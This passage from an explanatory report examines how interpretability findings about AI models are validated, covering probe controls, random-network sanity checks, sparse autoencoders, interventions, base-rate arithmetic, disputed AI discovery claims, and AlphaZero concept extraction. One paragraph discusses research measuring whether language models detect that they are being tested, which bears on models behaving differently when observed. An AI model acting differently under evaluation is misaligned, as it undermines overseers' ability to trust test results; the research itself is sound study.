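On activations from ELMo, an early language model, a linear probe reached 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the random tags, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a small neural network reached 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The second probe can memorise almost any assignment of tags, so its accuracy on the real task is weak evidence about ELMo. Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second gave higher selectivity (31.4 points against 26.0).

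Low selectivity means only that researchers can't tell what information the probe used, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), so the concept may still be in the model. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) also questions the assumption that activations can't encode a random task. If they can, success on the control task comes partly from the activations, not just the probe.

Probes can take shortcuts other than memorising words, and these need different controls. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict which internal states from a model's written reasoning lead to the right answer when transplanted. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. To control for this, the researchers shuffled the labels among states at the same position.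 All 50 of the main probes beat this control, by an average AUC of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in another. Abdelwahab and colleagues limited memorisation more directly by shrinking the probe to fewer than 80 parameters, and it still detected concepts well.

### Networks that have learned nothing

If a method reveals what a network has learned, its results should change when that learning is removed. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, applied this test to heat maps for image classifiers. They replaced a trained network's parameters with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and redrew the maps. Maps from GradCAM changed, but those from Guided Backpropagation, a popular method, did not, however much of the network the researchers randomized. The Guided Backpropagation maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program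 that outlines objects and involves no training.

The researchers also trained networks on images with shuffled labels. One network had memorised random labels for handwritten digits, yet Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit. That map would convince anyone who expects a classifier to rely on the digit. The test rules out methods whose output doesn't depend on what the network learned. However, *Don't Get Me Wrong* (2022) cites later work showing that the results vary with the data, so a method that passes on one set of images may not be trustworthy on another. Verbal explanations can mislead in the same way as the digit map. A tool's report that a model is deciding to soften bad news may be highly plausible and still wrong about the model, so *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) requires a check that could refute the description.

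Untrained networks have also caused trouble for the sparse autoencoder, a tool that looks for concepts nobody has named in advance. It rests on the idea that a network stores more concepts than it has activations, each as a direction, with only a few active at once. The autoencoder turns the activations x into a much longer list z, in which most entries are zero, and then rebuilds x from that list:

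x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + b

Each direction d is a candidate concept vector. Training makes the following quantity small, on average over many inputs:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term measures how far the rebuilt activations are from the originals. The second adds up the sizes of the entries in z, which pushes most of them to zero. λ sets the balance between the two terms. Afterwards, a language model usually names each entry based on the texts that activate it most.

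Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained such autoencoders on the Pythia language models and on copies with random parameters. They had a language model describe each entry, then scored the description by whether it helped a language model pick out the words that activated the entry. In the largest model they tested, with 6.9 billion parameters, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. The scores fell to near chance only when the researchers fed in fresh noise for every word. This suggests that a random network passes on enough of the structure of ordinary text for an autoencoder to find.

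Entries in the random networks tended to respond to one word or a handful of words, while those in the trained networks became less tied to particular words in later layers, as one would expect of abstract concepts. The standard scores did not reflect this difference. Heap and colleagues also mention earlier work on chess, where autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. They suggest that a concept such as a knight fork need not correspond to anything that stands out in the raw input. This is mildly encouraging for anyone studying game-playing programs, but each new domain needs its own comparison with an untrained network.

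### Other examples, other prompts

A vector can be selective and still depend heavily on the examples used to fit it, as well as on training. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) fitted vectors for 32 concepts in one scene-recognition network twice, using a different collection of labelled photographs each time. The vectors detected their concepts well, with an average AUC above 0.85. But the average cosine similarity between the two vectors for the same concept was 0.078. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, so the two vectors for a concept were, on average, almost unrelated.

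The explanations changed as well. The network seemed to recognise hockey arenas by grandstands, goals and ice rinks with one collection, and by playthings and roads with the other. Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that differences between the collections caused this. Dogs, for example, appear in 12% of one and 0.5% of the other. The network may still have a concept of a dog, because many directions can separate the same photographs. But a researcher who calls one of those directions *the* network's concept should check whether other photographs give a similar direction.

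In language models, the direction a method finds can depend on the wording around the examples. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) examines a method for measuring whether a model detects that it is being tested. Researchers average the model's activations over prompts that announce a test, then subtract the average over prompts that suggest ordinary use to get a direction. Noël wrote six framings of each kind and paired them in all 36 ways around identical tasks. Two directions built from the same pair of framings but different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995. With different framings, the similarity fell to 0.37.

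Researchers had used the resulting scores to ask whether larger models are more aware of being tested, and two groups had published opposite answers. Noël reproduced both trends on four sizes of the same model by changing only the ordinary-use framing. The correlation between score and size was +0.94 with one pair of framings and −0.82 with another. Differences between models accounted for just 0.8% of the variation in the scores. Adding tasks would barely help, because the framings rank the models differently, but averaging over many framings would help. Noël criticizes the measurement, and the result leaves open whether models represent being tested.

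### A model that always answered yes

In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) examine in unusual detail what produces a high probe score. They asked a language model with 0.6 billion parameters whether a conclusion followed from a set of premises. Of 1,200 conclusions, half were valid and half contained a single change that made them invalid. The model answered YES every time, so its accuracy was 50%. A linear probe on its activations reached an AUC of 0.964.

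The researchers first ruled out that the probe had memorised particular forms of argument. The questions came from 30 logical structures, each written out in 20 topics. The researchers trained the probe on 29 structures, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for all 30. The AUC was at least 0.90 on every left-out structure.

They then measured how well simpler methods or less relevant information would do. One method counted the words that the conclusion shared with the premises. Another used a frozen encoder, a ready-made model that turns text into numbers, without adjusting it for this task. They also tested probes on the original model's activations after removing the premises or replacing them with those of another question.

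| Basis for the judgement | AUC |
|---|---|
| Frozen text encoder | 0.642 |
| Words shared by premises and conclusion | 0.759 |
| Probe, premises removed | 0.817 |
| Probe, premises from another question | 0.828 |
| The model's own preference for YES over NO | 0.887 |
| Probe, full question | 0.964 |

The probe easily beats both text baselines, so it wasn't relying on word counts alone. But its AUC of 0.817 without any premises is a problem, since nobody can judge whether a conclusion follows from premises they haven't seen. Apparently many of the altered conclusions, especially the negated ones, looked implausible on their own. The most convincing evidence comes from conclusions where the researchers swapped who did what but kept the same words. On these, the AUC was 0.915 with the premises and 0.592 without them.

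The most revealing comparison is with the model's own preference for YES over NO. The model scores both words before answering, and the gap between the scores was usually larger for valid conclusions. But YES scored higher even for invalid ones, so the model always answered YES. Moving the cut-off to a single value fitted on other structures raised accuracy from 50% to 81%, so most of the knowledge that seemed hidden in the activations had reached the output. The probe's real advantage was 0.077 (0.964 against 0.887), and it shrank to 0.008 in a model with 8 billion parameters.

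Villuri and colleagues also asked the model where an ant would end up after a series of moves on a grid. The wrong answers were correct answers to other questions, so an answer alone could not show whether it was right. The probe scored 0.704 on short paths but only 0.581, close to chance, on long ones. The model had probably worked out little on the long paths, so the probe's low score there makes its positive results more believable. In another experiment, where models wrote their own conclusions, ten simple features of the visible text, such as its length, predicted correctness at least as well as the probes did.

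All this is good evidence that the activations contain information about validity. Villuri and colleagues acknowledge that their probes are correlational, because they didn't change the activations to see whether the answers would change too.

### Changing the activations

To test whether a network uses a concept, researchers alter its activations partway through a computation and let the rest run. They can amplify a concept vector v, as Schut and colleagues did with AlphaZero, or remove it:

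amplify: h′ = h + αv

remove: h′ = h − (h · v)v

The number α sets the strength of the push, and the second formula assumes that v has length 1. If v stands for king safety, amplifying it should make a chess network play as though the king were safer. Researchers should make this prediction before the experiment, because afterwards they could find an explanation for almost any change in play. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) formally requires the predicted and observed changes in an output to differ by no more than a stated tolerance.

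Pushing activations in any direction disturbs a network, so the effect also has to be specific to the concept. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, tested vectors meant to represent truth. They gave a model the words "The city of Riga is in", added the vector to its activations, and measured how much more the probability of "Latvia" changed than that of a random continuation of the same length.

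This test covers two of their five criteria for a valid probe:

- correlation: the probe works on new examples of the kind it was trained on
- generalisation: it works on other subjects, such as medicines after training on cities
- manipulation: moving the activations along its direction changes the output
- locality: the change falls mainly on the relevant words
- selectivity, which their main experiments leave aside.

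Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad applied these criteria to 16 language models and found that a probe can meet some and fail others. Their own probe had the largest specific effect, 0.439 on a standardised scale, compared with 0.155 for the simplest alternative. Another probe reached 0.411 but transferred poorly to new subjects, so its vector influenced the output without reliably tracking truth. Several probes also failed on statements about invented places, such as a city of Staakess in Marbate. A model can't have learned whether these statements are true, but probes trained only on true and false statements often confidently classified them as one or the other. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad blame the assumption that a model represents as false everything it doesn't represent as true. They also object to treating people's labels as a record of what the model has learned.

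Removing a vector can mislead in a less obvious way. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) explains why with a network that stores the same fact y twice, as h = (y, y). If a probe reads the first copy, removing the probe's direction leaves (0, y). The network's performance then collapses if it also reads the first copy, but doesn't change if it reads the second. Neither outcome shows whether the network depends on y, because y is still there in both cases and a new probe can recover it.

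Jiang found the same thing in trained networks. One tracked how deeply brackets were nested. Removing the probe's direction lowered the network's accuracy by nearly a third, but a new probe fitted to the altered activations was still right every time. Jiang's remedy is to keep removing directions until no linear probe does better than chance, then delete all of them from the running network. In two pretrained models, this eliminated 71% and 89% of the original accuracy, while deleting the same number of random directions eliminated less than 3%. That is much better evidence that the network uses the fact, though it may still store the fact in a form that linear probes can't read.

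The opposite error is also possible. Jiang cites work by Makelov and others in which an intervention changed the output as if a feature had changed, but acted through a pathway the network doesn't normally use.

An intervention can also succeed when the vector is mislabeled. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) describes a vector built from pairs of passages and meant to capture whether a text has moral content. One passage in each pair was supposed to be morally neutral, but many of these were morally bad, so the vector separated good from bad instead of moral from neutral. It was still stable, and earlier work had found that such badly matched pairs can produce causally active vectors. Someone would have to try the vector on a neutral text to find the mistake, because repeating the same intervention would never expose it.

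### Planting a known answer

Since each of these tests can mislead, researchers also check their methods on networks whose contents they already know. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time, and trained four types of sparse autoencoder to find them. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real networks, all four autoencoders reconstructed the activations fairly well, capturing 71% of the variation. But three of them recovered only 7–9% of the directions, and the best recovered 43%. Almost all the directions they found were among the most common. An unfamiliar concept may well be rare, so a sparse autoencoder could miss it. Accurate reconstruction is also weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the right directions.

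Korznikov and colleagues tested autoencoders on real language models, where nobody knows the right directions. They compared ordinary autoencoders with versions whose key components they had fixed at or near random values. The restricted versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for the ordinary ones, and 0.73 against 0.72 on a test of targeted edits to the model's behaviour. So even a successful edit didn't show that training had found meaningful directions.

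In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) planted whole rules in 720 language models. They trained each model to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten pieces of information, only one to four of which mattered. Some models learned to explain their rule correctly, some gave no explanation, and some confidently described a false rule. Another AI system saw ten of a model's decisions and the output of one interpretability tool, and had to predict the model's other decisions.

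When the models explained themselves correctly, asking them worked at least as well as any tool. When they didn't, tools that measure how sensitive a decision is to each piece of information raised accuracy by 3–5 percentage points. Sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing, which maps paths of computation through a network, gave no reliable benefit. Zhong and colleagues' analysis suggests this is because the output of the unhelpful tools mostly reflected what information the model had received, and had little to do with which parts of that information decided the answer.

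These planted rules were short, and the examiners knew their form. A method that fails to find them is unlikely to do better on AlphaZero, but one that succeeds might still miss a concept that is longer or has a form the examiners don't know.

### Neurons, directions and groups of directions

All these methods require choosing which parts of a network to examine. Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders partly because single neurons, the units that each produce one activation, seemed to mix unrelated concepts. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire disputed this in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, estimating that roughly 90% of the neurons in one open language model have one main function. A month later, Anthropic researchers reported in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts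 at once. Arora, Wu and colleagues had already found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) that neurons in one type of layer, the MLP layers, describe a model's computation as sparsely as autoencoders do.

Whether a neuron is clean or mixed depends partly on how one counts its meanings. Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, so a neuron that rose for French text and fell for computer code would count as clean. It would count as mixed if each neuron were allowed only one meaning. Anthropic's finding is about what a neuron contributes at one moment, so the same neuron could still do different jobs in different texts.

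Larger units may suit other parts of a network. The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico* reports that Goodfire's technology chief, Dan Balsam, expects researchers to need several tools. Some vision models represent a rabbit in a few dimensions, with the ears in one place and the face in another. A search for single directions might find "rabbit ears" and "rabbit face" separately and miss that they belong together. Before researchers claim that a network divides the world in a surprising way, they should check whether they find the same division using a different unit.

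### Accurate about the model, wrong about the world

*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of ground truth: what determines the answer in the world, and what influences the model's prediction, even if that is a spurious correlation. Random labels, untrained networks and interventions can only check a finding against what influences the model's prediction. Villuri and colleagues could say that their model's activations tracked valid reasoning because they had built the questions and knew which conclusions followed.

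Suppose researchers extract KataGo's concept of a safe group. Their probe is selective, fails on an untrained network and works on unfamiliar types of position. A second collection of games gives nearly the same vector. When they amplify it, KataGo stops defending groups under threat, as they predicted, and amplifying random vectors has no such effect. They have excellent evidence that KataGo represents group safety and relies on it. But none of these experiments tested whether the groups KataGo treats as safe survive, and KataGo would still lose its ring to the attacker.

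## How much does a successful test prove?

Suppose someone checks the groups that KataGo treats as safe, and every one survives. How much this proves depends on how easily a false rule could have passed the same check, and on how many false rules were among the examiner's candidates.

### Ten thousand candidates

Models can propose findings much faster than people can check them. *The Need for Verification in AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* (Cornelio, Ito and colleagues, 2025) calls this a verification bottleneck. Even a good test may leave an examiner with mostly false findings. Suppose a model proposes 10,000 findings, of which 1% are true, and the examiner's test passes 80% of true findings and 5% of false ones.

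| Stage | True findings left | False findings left | Share that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any test | 100 | 9,900 | 1% |
| After one test | 80 | 495 | 80 / (80 + 495) = 14% |
| After a second, independent test | 64 | about 25 | 64 / (64 + 25) = 72% |
| After a second test that shares the first one's errors | 64 | about 248 | 64 / (64 + 248) = 21% |

The test rejects 19 of every 20 false findings, but there are 99 times as many false findings as true ones, so the 5% that pass still outnumber the true ones. A second test with the same pass rates helps a lot if its mistakes are unrelated to the first one's, because only 5% of the 495 remaining false findings then pass again. It helps little in the last row, where half of them pass again.

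Bayes' rule gives the same results in terms of odds:

odds after a pass = odds before × (pass rate of true findings / pass rate of false findings)

The odds start at 1 to 99. Passing each independent test multiplies them by 0.80/0.05 = 16, while passing the test with shared errors multiplies them by only 0.80/0.50 = 1.6.

An examiner who wants a better test should usually start by reducing the number of false findings that pass. If all 100 true findings passed the first test, the share of passing findings that are true would rise only from 14% to 17%. If instead 0.5% of false findings passed rather than 5%, that share would rise to 62%.

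The share of suggestions that are true before testing matters just as much. If that share were 10% instead of 1%, 64% of the suggestions that passed one test would be true. Nobody knows the share for a superhuman model's stranger suggestions. Earlier batches can give a rough figure, as hit rates do in the search for antibiotics, but only if the new batch is similar. An examiner could also estimate the share by testing a few dozen randomly chosen suggestions as thoroughly as possible.

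### Checks that make the same mistakes

Two checks can look different and still share their errors. In the invented orchard example, the first network found that reddish soil lowers yields. A second network trained on the ageing satellite's red-tinted pictures would probably produce the same result, and another year of pictures from that satellite might also appear to confirm it. Two AI judges trained on similar text could accept the same false claim. A person who walks through the orchards with a soil chart may make mistakes, but the satellite's tint won't be the cause.

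Examiners can partly measure this overlap by running both checks on findings they already know to be false. If each check passes 5% of these findings and the errors are independent, about 25 in 10,000 should pass both. In the example with shared errors, about 250 would. But examiners can only include the kinds of error they have thought of.

One way to get two quite different checks on a formula is to test it against theory as well as data. Cornelio and colleagues describe AI-Descartes, a system that generates formulas from data and then uses automated theorem proving to check whether known theory implies them. Noisy data could produce a bad formula, but the noise is unlikely to make that formula follow from the laws of physics. The method needs a theory written as axioms, and Cornelio and colleagues acknowledge that it works only for certain problems in the physical sciences. A true formula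 that is really new may also not follow from existing theory, so failing this check doesn't refute it.

### Why the best-ranked predictions disappoint

Examiners usually start by testing the candidates that the model scores highest. These scores are usually too high, even if the model doesn't overestimate candidates on average.

Let T be a candidate's true value, e the model's error, and P = T + e the predicted score. Suppose that T and e are independent and both follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean zero. The expected true value of a candidate with score P is then

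E[T | P] = P · var(T) / (var(T) + var(e))

where var, the variance, measures how widely a quantity varies. If true values and errors vary equally, the fraction is one half, so a predicted score of 4 implies an expected true value of 2. The reason is that a score of 4 can come from an outstanding candidate or from a fairly good one with a lucky error, and fairly good candidates are much more common. With both standard deviations equal to 1, a true value of 2 with an error of 2 is about 55 times as likely as a true value of 4 with no error.

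Searching through more candidates makes the overestimate larger. The highest-scoring of 100 candidates would typically have a predicted score of about 3.5 and a true value of about 1.8. The highest-scoring of 10,000 would have a predicted score of about 5.4 and a true value of about 2.7. The larger search finds a better candidate, but the overestimate grows from about 1.8 to about 2.7.

Some models correct for this. A model trained to minimize squared error makes predictions closer to the average when the evidence is weak, at least on cases like those in its training data. But a search for the most extreme candidates tends to lead to unfamiliar cases, where the model's errors are larger and this correction is no longer reliable. The ranking is still a sensible guide to what to test first. The examiner needs new measurements to find out how good the top candidates are, because the old ones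 influenced which candidates came out on top.

### What makes a test severe

The philosopher Deborah Mayo calls a test of a claim severe if the claim would probably have failed had it been false. KataGo's games against the purpose-built attacker were a severe test of the rule that large connected groups are safe, but its ordinary games were not, because KataGo could win them while misjudging rings.

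A test can be severe against one kind of error and useless against another. One more year of satellite pictures would severely test whether the link between red soil and poor harvests was a coincidence, but would hardly test whether the satellite had caused the link.

A claim can be true even if the test that seemed to confirm it was worthless. General relativity correctly predicts that gravity shifts light towards the red end of the spectrum, and in 1924 the astronomer Walter Sydney Adams announced that he had observed this. According to Cornelio and colleagues, both his measurements and his theoretical assumptions were flawed, and critics cited the episode against Einstein for decades until later experiments corrected the mistake.

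By the arithmetic of the 10,000 candidates, a finding that has passed one test has a 14% chance of being true. Mayo objects to judging a single claim by the batch it came from, because a claim that has survived a very rigorous test doesn't become poorly tested just because other claims in the batch were false. That seems fair once an examiner knows a lot about the claim. But someone with thousands of suggestions and a small laboratory still needs the base rate to predict how many follow-up experiments will fail.

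Under both approaches, a success is weaker evidence if it was selected from many tests. If an examiner tests 100 false claims, each with a 5% chance of passing, at least one will pass 99.4% of the time. The examiner will therefore almost always have a success to report, even though every claim is false. If the examiner reports only that success, readers can't judge it without knowing about the other 99 claims.

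### From old data to another laboratory

Researchers use several kinds of test to confirm a prediction, and each leaves different errors undetected.

| Test | What a pass helps to rule out | How a false claim can still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Fit to old data | Plain conflict with known facts | Someone chose the claim because it fitted |
| Held-out sample, set aside at random before training | Memorising individual cases | The sample has the same camera, hospital or bias as the training data |
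| Split by date, with older cases for training and newer ones for testing | Patterns that soon stop holding | Later answers leak into training, or researchers adjust the model after seeing them |
| Prospective test, with an outcome nobody knows yet | Leakage of the answer and adjustment after the fact | The measuring instrument errs, or the prediction was too easy |
| Replication by another laboratory | Mistakes peculiar to one team or its equipment | Both laboratories use the same flawed method |

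A test on held-out samples proves less when those samples are closely related to the training data. If an image of a patient's left eye is in the training set and one of the right eye is in the held-out sample, a network might do well by recognising the patient. Training on cases from before a chosen date and testing on later ones is closer to how people will use the model, since they'll apply it to future cases. But if a language model was trained on much of the internet, researchers may struggle to show that its training data included nothing from after that date.

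A prospective test avoids that problem if the researchers write down the prediction, and what would count as failure, before the experiment. The prediction also has to be risky. Someone who predicts that a randomly chosen compound won't kill a particular bacterium will almost always be right, and nobody will learn much from it. But if researchers suspect that their instrument is faulty, they will learn more from a second laboratory repeating an old experiment with a different instrument than from testing ten new predictions with the same one.

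### When the model may have seen the answer

Leakage means the answer reached the model before the test, through its training data, its prompts or the reference lists it used. A leaked answer may still be true, but getting it right is no evidence that the model can answer questions that nobody has answered yet. Leakage can also make a known result look new, as happened with a compound proposed by the materials model MatterGen. Two disputes in biology show why examiners should ask separately whether a finding is true, who or what found it, and whether anyone knows what the thing that was found does.

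One example involves Google's AI co-scientist, a system of cooperating language-model agents. Given a research goal, it runs a tournament in which agents propose, criticise and refine hypotheses, according to a blog post quoted in *ay ay ay ai*. José Penadés, Tiago Costa and colleagues at Imperial College London tested it by asking how cf-PICIs spread so widely among bacteria. These small genetic elements live as parasites on phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. A phage has a head, which holds its DNA, and a tail, which attaches to a bacterium. cf-PICIs build their own heads but have no tails, so they cannot infect anything alone. Yet Imperial College London's *‘Microbial piracy’ uncovers new way to fight drug-resistant infections* reports that they occur in more than 200 bacterial species.

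The team had already found the answer by experiment but had not published it. The heads leave the cell without tails and pick up tails from various phages outside. *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer* reports that the AI's top-ranked hypothesis matched this mechanism. Some of the AI's other four leading hypotheses opened new lines of research in the team's laboratories. The Cognitive Revolution's *What did Google's AI Co-Scientist "Discover"?* says the system reached the hypothesis "entirely on its own".

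But much of the answer was already public. *A widespread family of phage-inducible chromosomal islands only steals bacteriophage tails* (Alqurainy, Miguel-Romero and colleagues, 2023) had reported that these elements take phage tails to produce infective particles. Penadés co-wrote the paper, and the AI system had received it, according to a New Scientist article quoted by the forum commenter noggin scratcher. At the time, the team thought the elements could take tails only from phages infecting the same cell. The article suggests the AI may have succeeded because it missed this apparent limitation. Penadés told the magazine that everything had been published "in different bits" and that the system put them together.

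The evidence for the mechanism comes from the team's experiments, and the AI's agreement adds little to it. The match is better evidence about the co-scientist, but one question isn't much of a test. If five hypotheses seem equally plausible to anyone who has read the 2023 paper, a system that ranked them at random would put the right one first 20% of the time. Researchers could estimate how hard the question was by asking specialists who have read the paper but don't know the new result to rank the hypotheses. They could also run the system again without the paper.

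### The enzyme system that Claude found

In the other dispute, the two sides disagree about whether anything leaked at all. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system* (2026) announced in September that Claude had found a system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence that biologists turned into a gene-editing tool. Constantin's *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (2026) describes the search. Anthropic asked Claude agents to search a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters for new systems built around reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. In 21.5 hours, the agents scored 3,564 families of possible partner genes and filed 19 reports for people to read. While reading the raw DNA beside an unusual enzyme, one agent wrote that it could see a repeating pattern "by eye".

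Anthropic calls the system ART. It consists of a reverse transcriptase, a partner gene, and a row of 3 to 21 evenly spaced repeats. The pattern almost certainly exists, since anyone with the DNA sequence can count the repeats. The row also seems to be active. In published data from one phage, short RNAs copied from the row made up as much as 8% of the phage's RNA 15 minutes after infection.

It is much less clear who found it. Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen says that his team had studied the same enzymes for four years, had known of the repeats for more than a year, and had shared unpublished work with Claude. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026) reports that Mestre worries Anthropic used this information to train later models. Anthropic replied that it knew of no published description of ART, that it had not trained Claude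 on user transcripts, and that its biology team had no access to them. Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) adds that Mestre doesn't accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking the work and says he can't prove that it did. He thinks it more likely that human direction and earlier knowledge contributed more than the word "autonomous" implies.

These statements can mostly be reconciled. The Copenhagen team may have noticed the repeats first, and Claude may have found them again without any leak. In that case, ART was new to the published literature, but some people working on these enzymes already knew about it. Mestre's account would also strengthen the case that the pattern is real, because a second team had seen it.

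*Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, an Anthropic technical report by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, offers evidence of independent discovery. Transcripts show Claude examining the DNA directly, and the researchers trace its recognition of the repeats to internal signals that respond to repeated DNA. This helps explain how the agent recognised the pattern once it was looking at it, but it is weaker evidence about why the agent looked there, which earlier exposure might have influenced. Humans also contributed more than the announcement suggests. Bot Mutiny quotes the report as saying that in a later phase "the authors directed the analysis and Claude wrote and ran the code".

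Comparing the Copenhagen team's dated drafts with Anthropic's report could show whether the team had described the same system. To test for leakage through training, Anthropic could repeat the search with a model trained before the team began sharing its work. If that model also found ART, a leak wouldn't be needed to explain the discovery. If it didn't, the result would be ambiguous, because an older model might be less capable.

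Neither outcome would show what ART does. Anthropic's researchers have not shown that the enzyme is active or that it edits genes, and its resemblance to CRISPR is in layout. Anthropic points out that only a handful of known systems share ART's features and that all of them can cut, copy or paste DNA. This is a good reason to investigate, but those systems may not be representative, because biologists are more likely to have described systems that turned out to do something interesting.

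Some biologists deny that finding the pattern was a discovery. *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes a widely shared post in which a biologist argued that finding an odd cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part. This view may be too dismissive, since CRISPR also began as an unexplained repeat. To find out what ART does, researchers would have to test whether the purified enzyme copies the short RNAs into DNA, and whether phages without the repeats infect bacteria less well.

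## What did the chess and Go studies confirm?

Games are the easiest place to check knowledge extracted from a superhuman model. The rules are exact and complete, so an examiner can set up any position perfectly. A computer can play hundreds of games from one position with very little computation, and every game ends in an undisputed result. Players have also recorded their ideas for centuries, which makes it easier to tell whether an idea is new.

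But the result of a game doesn't show whether any single move was correct. Databases give the outcome under perfect play for chess positions with at most seven pieces. For almost all other positions, people rely on the strongest programs, and human opponents can't expose those programs' ordinary mistakes. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* reports an Elo rating of 5,185 for AlphaGo Zero, a version of AlphaGo that learned only by self-play. No human Go player has passed 3,900. By the Elo formula, a player rated 3,900 would win about one game in 1,600 against AlphaGo Zero. A superhuman program may still be far from perfect. *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* reports that the version of AlphaGo that beat the world's top player, Ke Jie, 3–0 in 2017 lost 89–11 to AlphaGo Zero a few months later.

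### Familiar ideas in AlphaZero

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues searched AlphaZero for ideas that people already had (*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, 2022). They trained linear probes to read concepts such as material advantage from its activations, and many of the probes were accurate even though AlphaZero had learned without human games. According to The Decoder's *alphazero learns human concepts*, AlphaZero first learned the value of the pieces, then gained basic opening knowledge in a burst, followed by a long period of refinement.

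The researchers could calculate the right answers, since a few lines of code can count the pieces on a board. People and AlphaZero arrived at these concepts separately, which is modest evidence that the concepts reflect chess itself and not just human habit.

McGrath and colleagues also searched without labels, by splitting the activations into a small number of recurring patterns. One pattern showed which squares the opponent's pieces could reach. But Press and Golubev (2026) note in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* that most of the patterns in later layers remain uninterpreted. Lomasov and colleagues also found familiar concepts harder to read in the deeper layers of their chess network. The later layers are therefore a sensible place to look for any ideas AlphaZero may have that people lack.

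### Finding a concept that nobody has named

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched those layers in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, the final version of a study they released in 2023. They began with positions from AlphaZero's games in which two versions of the program, 75 Elo points apart, chose different moves. Such positions are more likely to involve something AlphaZero learned late in training.

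In each position, AlphaZero's search produces a line of play that it prefers and others that it rejects. If it prefers a line for a reason, the activations along that line should differ consistently from those along a rejected one. Let z⁺ₜ be the activations at one layer after *t* moves of the preferred line, and z⁻ₜ the activations after *t* moves of a rejected line. The researchers find a concept vector v by solving this problem:

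minimise ‖v‖₁, subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every t ≤ T

T is the length of the line. As with the sparse autoencoders, minimising ‖v‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of v's entries, pushes most of them to zero, so the vector depends on few activations. The condition requires the preferred line to score at least as high as the rejected one at every step. A vector of zeros would satisfy this, so in practice the preferred line has to score higher by some margin.

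Suppose a layer had only three activations, and after one move they were (5, 2, 1) on the preferred line and (3, 2, 0) on the rejected line. The vector (1, 0, 0) gives these lines scores of 5 and 3, so it separates them using a single activation. Each further move adds another inequality and rules out some vectors. Schut and colleagues added more inequalities by including rejected lines that branch off later. They ignored pairs of lines that AlphaZero rated about equally, because the choice between them might be arbitrary. If the preferred line worked by preventing something, such as the loss of a piece, they reversed the inequality.

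Finding such a vector is weak evidence that the line involves a general idea, because some vector will nearly always fit. Layer 19, one of the two layers searched, has 16,384 activations, so a vector there has that many numbers to adjust, and a single position supplies far fewer inequalities to satisfy. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that some of their vectors apply to just one position, so they used two filters to remove these and any that represent familiar ideas.

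### The teachability and novelty filters

To test whether a vector captures something learnable, the researchers collected more positions, which they call prototypes, in which the vector separated AlphaZero's preferred line from a rejected one. Their student was an earlier version of AlphaZero, the latest one that chose the fully trained network's move less than 20% of the time. They trained the student to imitate the fully trained network on some of the prototypes, then tested it on the rest. Because any lesson from a stronger player might help, they trained other students on random positions from AlphaZero's games for comparison.

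Students taught with prototypes improved much more than the others. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, they played the concept's test positions as well as AlphaZero did after another 10,000 to 250,000 steps of ordinary training. The teachability stage removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

However, students taught with prototypes also improved more on random positions than students taught with random positions. The prototypes may therefore have been better chess lessons in general, and only part of the gain was specific to the concept. The filter also treats the full network's move as correct. An early version of KataGo taught with positions containing rings could learn to treat the rings as safe, and this mistake would pass the filter.

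The novelty filter is meant to remove ideas that human games already contain. Schut and colleagues fed the network 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and 17,184 from grandmasters' games. They calculated the rank of each set of activations, which is the number of independent directions in which the activations vary. At layer 19, the rank was 8,269 for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for the grandmasters'. The boards themselves had a rank of 728 for AlphaZero and 730 for the grandmasters, so a greater variety of board positions doesn't seem to explain the difference.

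To score one concept vector, they rebuilt it as closely as possible from *k* directions found in human games, uʰ, and then from *k* directions found in AlphaZero's games, uᵃ:

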